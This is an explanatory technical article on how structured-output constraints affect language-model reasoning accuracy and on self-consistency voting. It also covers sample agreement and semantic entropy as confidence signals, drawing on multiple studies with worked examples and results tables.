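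For most models, the loss seems to come from a change in how they write out their reasoning. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free ones, and the median difference across all outputs was 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the format shortened or lengthened the output most. This pattern was almost the same with and without the constraint.

A format can also lead a model to reason more. OLMo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with a quick guess when it could write freely. The reasoning field prevented these guesses, which explains most of the model's gains on that test.

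For the open-weight models, the constraint raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 55.7%. A program that has to read the output would normally gain far more from the extra valid outputs than it would lose from the drop in accuracy.

### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues also measured how much of the loss came from the prompt and how much from the constraint, but they found that the constraint caused most of it. In their remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first answers the question without the constraint. The program then adds this draft to the prompt, and the model generates the final output under the constraint.

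In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 using a schema with only an answer field. Ordinary constrained decoding returned `{"answer": "27"}`, which is the intermediate value of 2x − 1. With a draft, the model worked through the remaining steps and returned the correct answer, 14.

The draft also makes the required tokens more likely, which raises the feasible mass, so masking causes less distortion. The table shows the share of answers that were both correct and valid.

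| Model | GSM8K, constrained | GSM8K, with draft | MATH-500, constrained | MATH-500, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

On MATH-500, drafting improved accuracy even when both methods used the same total number of tokens. The 1B model scored 15.8% with a draft and 6.4% without one. The difference was smaller for the 8B model, which scored 32.2% with a draft and 28.6% without one.

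### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used MATH-500 with answers in JSON, so their results are directly comparable. The next table shows the published figures averaged over the six open-weight models in each study.

| Change in accuracy on MATH-500 | Lee and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From asking for JSON | −6.6 points | −3.1 points |
| From also enforcing it | −4.3 points | −19.7 points |

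A lack of room for reasoning does not explain the difference. The schema in the equation example had only an answer field, but Reddy and colleagues' schema for MATH-500 had a list of steps before the answer, and Lee and colleagues' schema had a reasoning field there.

Part of the explanation may be that a model can ignore a request for JSON but not a constraint. Reddy and colleagues scored the prompt-only outputs twice, once counting every correct answer and once counting only correct answers in valid JSON. The last column shows scores with the constraint added.

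| Model | JSON requested, all correct answers | JSON requested, correct and valid | JSON enforced, correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

If the two prompt-only scores come from similar prompts, many of the correct answers were in outputs that broke the format. Some of these models may have reasoned as usual because they were not following the schema. The constraint then made them follow the schema, and the resulting loss in accuracy looked like an effect of the constraint. Among answers that a program could use, adding the constraint changed accuracy by −0.4 to +3.4 points.

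In the second pass, the model only has to put a finished answer into JSON, which needs little reasoning. Yet for the four models that Reddy and colleagues analysed, 16% to 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer. Lee and colleagues also tested a second pass, and accuracy on MATH-500 stayed within about three points of free answers. Something other than weaker reasoning therefore probably contributed to the losses in Reddy and colleagues' experiment.

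One possible cause is mathematical notation. The backslash has a special meaning in JSON, so a LaTeX fraction such as `\frac{1}{2}` can change when a program reads it. Scoring rules may also reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. Using such rules on MATH-500, Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points. The loss fell to 6.6 points when they had a language model judge whether the answers were equivalent. But notation can't explain the gains from drafting on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers.

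Another difference is that Reddy and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with the constrainer XGrammar, while Lee and colleagues mostly tested newer models with a different constrainer, llguidance. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences. The evidence that masking has a large effect on reasoning is therefore weaker than the evidence that a free draft helps.

### Larger schemas and harder problems

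The size of the schema can matter more than the format. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested four commercial models on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another described a large JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A third asked for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of longer instructions. Fan did not use constrained decoding in these comparisons.

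| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Detailed prose | Large JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points, although it had lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. The main reason was that a 2,048-token limit cut off 49% of its JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the lower limit, and raising it barely helped.

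Smaller schemas did much less harm. With a single reasoning field before the answer, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o mini 58.3%, about the same as with ordinary reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning field could lower scores sharply. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with only an answer field and 58.7% when the schema also had a reasoning field.

Fan suggests that keeping track of fields, quotation marks and brackets competes with the mathematics, so only a model with spare capacity, one that finds the problem easy, can do both well. Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate without a format, but on problems both solved, Haiku typically used seven times as many tokens. This difference fits Fan's explanation but doesn't measure capacity directly. Sonnet's result was also unstable. When Fan repeated the test with the large schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the instability to changes in Anthropic's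 service.

Requiring a format may still make more capable models less accurate on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems with ordinary reasoning and 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems. On GPQA Diamond, it lost 4.0 percentage points. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. The AIME score with JSON rose to 94.7% when the model used Anthropic's extended thinking, which lets it reason before it starts the visible answer.

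Other work from 2026 has mixed results. Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) studied small models for phones and other low-cost uses. According to Fan, strict enforcement made every output in that study valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. Fan also describes what Zhou calls "structure snowballing", in which models that had to review their own work in a fixed format prioritized the format over the reasoning. Requiring a format could therefore make self-review worse at catching mistakes.

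### Reason first, format second

These studies disagree about the cause, but they mostly support letting the model finish reasoning through difficult problems before it has to follow a strict format. Developers can do this in several ways.

A small schema with a reasoning field before the answer is the remedy that needs the least computation, because it takes only one call to the model. In Fan's tests, it reduced accuracy little or not at all. It is not always enough, though, since the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested still lost several points with such a field.

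Many current models can instead reason in a separate passage before starting the formatted output. In Lee and colleagues' tests, switching on this thinking mode significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly lowered it in 11. It did not reliably help with writing tasks.

The most dependable method was to make two calls, one to answer freely and one to convert the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. It also harmed writing quality less. Asking Qwen3 8B to write directly in LaTeX lowered its quality score by 13.7 points, while converting a finished text lowered it by 6.1.

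Forcing the model to call an external tool immediately, however, lowers its accuracy. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini wrote only the arguments of the call, with no reasoning before them, and solved 10% of the problems instead of 60%. It solved 59% when it could reason in one turn and call the tool in the next.

Two calls use about twice as many tokens as one, according to Lee and colleagues. The extra time can be smaller if the server handles many requests together. Reddy and colleagues ran all of MATH-500 this way on one graphics processor.

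| Model | Free answers | Constrained decoding | Draft, then constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.29 min | 1.00 min | 1.36 min |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.38 min | 0.89 min | 1.30 min |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.21 min | 1.19 min | 1.45 min |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.15 min | 1.57 min | 1.78 min |

The draft added 13% to 46% to the time constrained decoding took. A user waiting for a single answer may notice a longer delay, because the second call can't start until the first finishes.

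Shortening the draft saves time but reduces the benefit. With Llama 3.1 8B, constrained decoding alone scored 28.6% on MATH-500. Adding a draft of up to 256 tokens raised this to 29.2%, and a draft of up to 1,024 tokens raised it to 34.8%. Raising the limit further made almost no difference.

A smaller model can do the formatting. On GSM8K, a 7B model that wrote the draft and a 1.5B model that formatted it together scored about 91%, compared with 86% for a 14B model under ordinary constrained decoding.

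In Reddy and colleagues' tests, the second call rarely corrected a wrong draft (at most 3.3% of the time), and it sometimes introduced an error into a correct one. When the answer is short, a program can catch such an error by checking that the value in the JSON matches the one in the draft.

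## Why can a vote among samples beat a single answer?

A language model that answers a question correctly on only 40% of its attempts can still be right most of the time under self-consistency, provided its wrong answers differ from one another. If many of the wrong answers are the same, voting can make the result worse.

### The procedure

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought independently and returns the most common final answer. The temperature must be above zero, or all the outputs would be the same. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and usually drew 40 samples. A vote needs at least three samples to change accuracy. Two answers either match or tie, and if ties are broken at random, the vote is right exactly as often as a single sample.

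In one GSM8K problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he travelled between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. In one sampled solution, the model subtracted both distances from 60. In another, it worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples reached the right answer, 25.

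### Adding up the lines of reasoning

Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, whereas a vote estimates which final answer is most probable across all possible lines of reasoning. Suppose a model can start a solution in three ways, and each start always leads to one particular answer.

| First step | Probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | wrong |
| B | 0.35 | right |
| C | 0.25 | right |

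Greedy decoding always takes A and is always wrong. But the right answer has a total probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so a vote among many samples will find it. Statisticians call this summing "marginalising over the reasoning". No program could list every possible chain of thought, but the share of samples that end in an answer estimates that answer's total probability. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that with unlimited samples, the vote returns the answer with the highest total probability.

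A majority vote doesn't need to weight samples by probability, because more probable reasoning already appears in more samples. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each PaLM solution on GSM8K by the probability the model gave it, and accuracy fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. This weighting counts the probability twice and favours short solutions. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the weights were nearly equal and accuracy was 74.1%.

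### The original results

The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding and with a vote among 40 samples. SVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% → 7.3% | 12.6% → 19.4% | 53.3% → 54.9% | 42.9% → 49.5% |
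| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% → 27.7% | 38.9% → 53.3% | 65.4% → 67.8% | 55.1% → 59.8% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% → 74.4% | 79.0% → 86.6% | 75.3% → 81.6% | 85.2% → 88.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% → 78.0% | 75.8% → 86.8% | 73.4% → 79.8% | 83.6% → 87.5% |

Voting helped in every case here, but it can only return an answer that the model produces. When the task was to join the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with and without voting.

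The vote also has to make up for the accuracy lost by sampling at random. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding but averaged 19.7% with one random sample. Voting among five samples raised this to 24.9%, and ten raised it to 25.3%. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which usually give most of the benefit.

Sampling different lines of reasoning from one prompt helped more than varying the prompt. "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" compared the two by having LaMDA answer each GSM8K math problem 40 times. A vote among the answers scored 27.7% when they were sampled from one prompt, and 19.2% when they came from greedy decoding with the worked examples in a different order each time.

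These results are from 2022, and newer models leave less room for improvement on such problems. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, found that with five votes, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini got only 3.9% of GSM8K problems wrong. The differences between one, three, five and nine votes were too small for their test to show which was best.

### Two votes with three samples

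The next table works out two cases by hand. In both, the model is usually wrong, and a random draw settles any tie.

| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.20 |
| At least two of three samples are right | 0.352 | 0.216 |
| One sample is right and the other two differ | 0.288 | 0.180 |
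| Accuracy of the vote | 0.352 + 0.288/3 = 0.448 | 0.216 + 0.180/3 = 0.276 |

When errors are scattered, a vote among three samples raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.448. A majority of the three is right less often than a single sample, but the wrong samples often disagree, and the right answer wins a third of the resulting three-way ties. When errors are concentrated, two samples often agree on the leading wrong answer, and accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.276. With five samples, accuracy rises further to 0.509 for scattered errors and falls further to 0.258 for concentrated errors.

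As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The right answer wins a large enough vote if it is more probable than each wrong answer separately, even if the model is right less than half the time, as the first case shows.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by Llama 3.2 1B at each of the MATH-500 problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, while the model's most common answer was right on 45% of the problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong. The vote's accuracy levelled off after about 64 samples.

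### How quickly the vote settles

The number of samples a vote needs depends mainly on the gap in probability between the two most probable answers. Suppose the right answer has probability p and a wrong answer has a smaller probability q. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The wrong answer can tie or win only if the total score S of n samples is zero or less.

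For any positive number t, the quantity e^(−tS) is at least 1 whenever S ≤ 0. The probability that S ≤ 0 is therefore no larger than the average value of e^(−tS). Because the samples are independent, this average is

(1 − p − q + p·e^(−t) + q·e^t)^n.

It is smallest when e^t = √(p/q), which gives

probability that the wrong answer ties or wins ≤ [1 − (√p − √q)²]^n.

The bound shrinks by the same factor with every added sample. Li and Long use the bound in this form and sum one term for each wrong answer. The table shows how many samples are enough to keep the risk from one wrong answer below 1%.

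| Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap | Enough samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 132 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 226 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 547 |

Halving the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers roughly quadruples the number of samples needed for a reliable vote. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this is unavoidable in general. If two answers share nearly all the probability and there are fewer than 1/gap² samples, the vote's chance of failing can stay above a fixed level however small the gap is.

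The two rows with a gap of 0.20 differ because 40% of samples in the first go to other answers, which leaves less random variation in the vote difference between the leading two. A simpler bound, used in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), depends only on the gap and the number of possible answers. For the earlier case with scattered errors, it limits the risk of a wrong result after 100 samples to 41%, while the bound derived here gives 9%. The actual risk is about 1%, so even the tighter bound overestimates the number of samples needed.

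The same calculation applies when the most probable answer is wrong. In the case with concentrated errors, the vote has at most an 8% chance of returning the right answer after 100 samples.

In *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) checked the predicted rate on real questions. They estimated (√p − √q)² for each question from 100 samples and measured how fast the vote settled on the most probable answer. The correlation between the estimated and measured rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across four combinations of model and test.

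As more samples are added, accuracy improves more slowly on a whole test than on a typical question, because a test usually contains some questions whose leading answers are almost equally probable. In Feng and colleagues' basic model of such a test, the remaining error with n samples is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. This applies only to questions whose most probable answer is right.

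### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet studied the same problem for groups of people in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If voters choose independently and each has the same chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right when that chance is above one half, and less likely when it is below.

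| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 5 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 97.9% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 2.1% |

Language models often choose among more than two answers. In the case with scattered errors, this is why being right 40% of the time was enough. With only two options, all the errors fall on the same wrong answer.

Samples from one model can be independent voters on a given question because, with the settings fixed, each run draws from the same probabilities and is unaffected by the others. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of 256 samples and found almost no correlation (about 0.0007) between attempts at the same problem after accounting for its difficulty. Across the whole test, the correlation was 0.40, because one wrong attempt suggests that the problem is hard and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

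The competence assumption fails because on some questions the model is no more likely to be right than wrong, and all its samples draw on the same learned errors. If it has learned a falsehood, a thousand samples will only give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to repeat it. Cai and colleagues point out that extra sampling leaves this systematic error unchanged.

Reasoning can concentrate a model's mistakes on the same wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. A model that reasons may make fewer mistakes overall, but a vote is less likely to correct the ones that remain.

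Using different models does not necessarily solve this problem. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine models acted as judges, and their errors were so strongly correlated that the nine votes were worth only about two independent ones.

### Temperature has two effects

Temperature changes both which answer the vote converges on and how many samples that takes (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*).

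The earlier example with three first steps shows the first effect. Temperature acts on token probabilities, not on the totals for final answers, so it can change which answer has the largest total.

| Temperature | A (wrong answer) | B and C (right answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% |

At a temperature of 0.25, most samples start with A, so a vote would return the wrong answer even with unlimited samples. At 0.5 and above, B and C together are more common than A.

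The example leaves out the mistakes that a higher temperature adds later in the reasoning. These spread the samples over more answers and tend to narrow the gap between the leading two, so the vote needs more samples to settle. In Li and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, raising the temperature lowered the accuracy of single samples but raised the accuracy the vote eventually reached. The best temperature was often close to 1 with many samples and lower with fewer.

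Wang and colleagues found that the exact sampling settings made little difference with PaLM, but they can matter more for a weak model on hard problems. Li and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with ten samples per question. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 31.4% across these temperatures and reached 36.1% at the best one. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct averaged 90.8% and reached 91.9%.

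### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Adding samples can raise accuracy on a test at first and then lower it. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* In one test, the model chose among four verdicts for each of 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased from 2 to 1,000.

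They attribute this to the test mixing two kinds of question. They call a question easy if the model's most probable answer is right, and hard if that answer is wrong. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it was right 34% of the time and gave a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be right on the first claim but less likely on the second.

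Accuracy can peak because votes on easy and hard questions may settle at different speeds. Chen and colleagues simulated questions with two possible answers, where the model was right 85% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. The table applies these rates to a test in which 60% of the questions are easy.

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
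| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 60.8% |

On the easy questions, almost all of the improvement comes from the first few samples. On the hard ones, the split between right and wrong answers is closer to even, so accuracy falls more slowly, but it keeps falling after accuracy on the easy ones has leveled off. With 25 samples, the vote is less accurate than a single answer, and with more samples its accuracy approaches 60%, the share of easy questions.

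For this two-answer model, Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of samples. If a share a of the questions is easy, and the model is right with probability p₁ on easy questions and p₂ on hard ones, the best number is about

2 × log[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

Here the formula gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five samples. It applies only when accuracy rises before it falls. For that to happen, there must be enough easy questions for the early gains to exceed the losses, and the easy questions must be further from an even split than the hard ones. If the hard questions are further from an even split, accuracy can fall first and rise later.

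To use this on a real test, a developer needs some questions with known answers, because they can't tell from the votes alone which questions are easy. Chen and colleagues fitted a more general curve to GPT-3.5's accuracy at six sample counts, from 2 to 100, and the curve closely predicted its accuracy at other counts.

The benefit of voting also depends on the type of question. Feng and colleagues found that results improved steadily on free-form tests such as GSM8K but often rose and fell on multiple-choice tests. They suggest that free-form errors are spread across many possible answers, while multiple-choice errors are limited to a few options, so a wrong option more often becomes the most common answer.

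## How often is the answer right when the samples agree?

Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Developers often use it as a confidence score because they can calculate it from the samples they already have. A program may accept an answer with high agreement. If agreement is low, it may flag the answer for a person to check or send the question to a more expensive model.

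The accuracy of high-agreement answers varies widely. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA Diamond question, the answer was right only 52% of the time. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave financial questions to the newer models GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about 94% of the highly consistent answers were right.

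### What agreement measures

Agreement estimates how concentrated a model's answers are. If a model gives the right answer to one question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer to another question 90% of the time, agreement is higher on the second.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out when high agreement would prove an answer right. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than half of a model's wrong answers, it can't make up more than half of all the model's answers either, so any answer with a share above 50% must be right. If the model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, a wrong answer's share can reach 100%, so no level of agreement proves an answer right.

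One study tested three chart-reading models by drawing each chart in eight styles and comparing the answers. When the most common answer was wrong, it typically made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the wrong answers, so 70% agreement would often not show that an answer is right. A developer can measure how often wrong answers agree only on questions with known answers.

Agreement also tends to be too high when there are few samples, because the score comes from whichever answer appeared most. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true share is 50%, but agreement averages 75% with three samples and 64% with eight. The share of matching pairs of samples avoids this bias, and in this example it averages 50% for any number of samples.

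### Measuring a confidence score

Researchers usually evaluate a confidence score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two right answers have agreement of 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers have 70% and 40%. The right answer has higher agreement in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher agreement than every wrong one, and 0.5 means agreement is no better than chance at telling them apart. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher agreement than right ones.

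AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time. A score that matches accuracy in this way is called calibrated.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning:

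1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples.

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if all ten differ. High entropy is a warning that the answer may be wrong. A more complex version that also uses the model's token probabilities performed similarly.

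Semantic entropy targets errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

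Grouping can also fail. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't suited to consistent errors that a model learned from its training data. A model can repeat such an error in ten answers with the same meaning, which gives an entropy of zero, just as it can with a well-known fact.

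### Self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods could separate two kinds of wrong answers from right ones. They call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's greedy answer, and inconsistent if any sample differs in meaning. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

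| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy went from one of the best methods to the worst on self-consistent errors. The samples of such an error all mean the same thing, so their entropy is close to zero. Right answers can't have much lower entropy, and some have higher entropy because their samples vary. The AUROC therefore falls to about 0.5 or lower.

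The last two rows use classifiers trained on a different set of questions. For the last row, a second language model reads the first model's answer, and a classifier checks the second model's internal state for signs of an error in that answer. This helped because the second model often did not make the same mistake as the first.

Tan and colleagues also compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. As models grow, a larger share of their errors may therefore be ones that checking for agreement can't detect.

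### Agreement on graduate-level science questions

Ding analysed data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who tested three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and AIME. They drew 50 samples for each question they ran, 265,000 in total. Ding calculated the rank correlation between how much the samples agreed and whether the most common answer was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

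The table shows the GPQA results. The last two columns compare the error rate on all questions with the error rate on questions where at least 80% of the samples agreed.

| Model | Average agreement | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, all results | Wrong, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 59% | 42% | 28% |
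| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement, but requiring 80% agreement lowered its error rate by only four percentage points. The same requirement lowered the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini with a chain-of-thought prompt by 14 points. Ding did not test the full GPT-4.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt, so that model's 48% error rate doesn't describe self-consistency as people normally use it.

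Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding repeated 48 questions with the four options in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, so a model can repeat the same letter partly because of its position. With only 48 questions, the size of this effect is uncertain.

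The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with known versions on 48 questions. Agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%), but both were right 48% of the time. Some GPQA questions may also have a wrong answer key, in which case a correct consensus would be marked wrong.

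Low agreement did not reliably show which questions to send to a larger model. In a simulation, sending low-agreement questions to a larger model gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%. Sending the difficult questions to the larger model did not help because it was no more accurate.

### How voting can hurt most questions but raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared one sample with a vote among 64 samples on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

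Both can be true because the gains on some questions are larger than the losses on others. Suppose a test has ten questions, and the model's most common answer is wrong on six of them.

| | Six questions | Four questions | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one sample is right | 20% | 55% | 34% |
| Chance that a very large vote is right | 0% | 100% | 40% |

Voting lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of the six questions and raises it by 45 on each of the other four, so average accuracy rises by six points even though accuracy falls on 60% of the questions. Because the average rises, Bahuguna's results don't give a user who wants as many right answers as possible a reason to stop voting, but they do show that a program could be more accurate if it could detect when not to vote. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 14 points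 over a single sample, but making that choice requires knowing the right answers.

Bahuguna tested two rules, called gates, for making this choice without knowing the right answers. The agreement gate draws eight samples and returns their plurality answer if at least 75% agree. Otherwise, it votes among 64 samples. It scored within 0.2 points of always using 64 samples, with about 30% to 40% fewer samples.

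This gate did not raise accuracy, largely because when six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 will usually pick the same answer. To raise it, the gate would have to detect when the most common answer is wrong, and agreement did not predict that well. The table shows how often the most common answer was right.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
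| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

For Qwen, high agreement was a useful but weak sign that an answer was right. For Llama, it made no clear difference, and the groups are too small to show that high-agreement answers were less accurate. Llama's accuracy was also close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Bahuguna could not explain why agreement predicted so little.

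The second gate used the average entropy of the tokens in four samples, on the theory that a model spreads its probability over more tokens when the answer is uncertain. But the average solution had 602 tokens and only one of them was the answer, so the score mostly reflected how predictable the wording was rather than how uncertain the answer was.

Bahuguna then compared the probability of the chosen answer letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, its chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as likely as any other. The reasoning had apparently settled the answer before the model wrote the letter, so the letter's probability was no help in choosing between conflicting samples.

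### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi's comparison of wrong answers, described in the previous section, used Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Both can answer with their reasoning mode on or off, so Althoubi could compare the two modes without changing either model's weights or training. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

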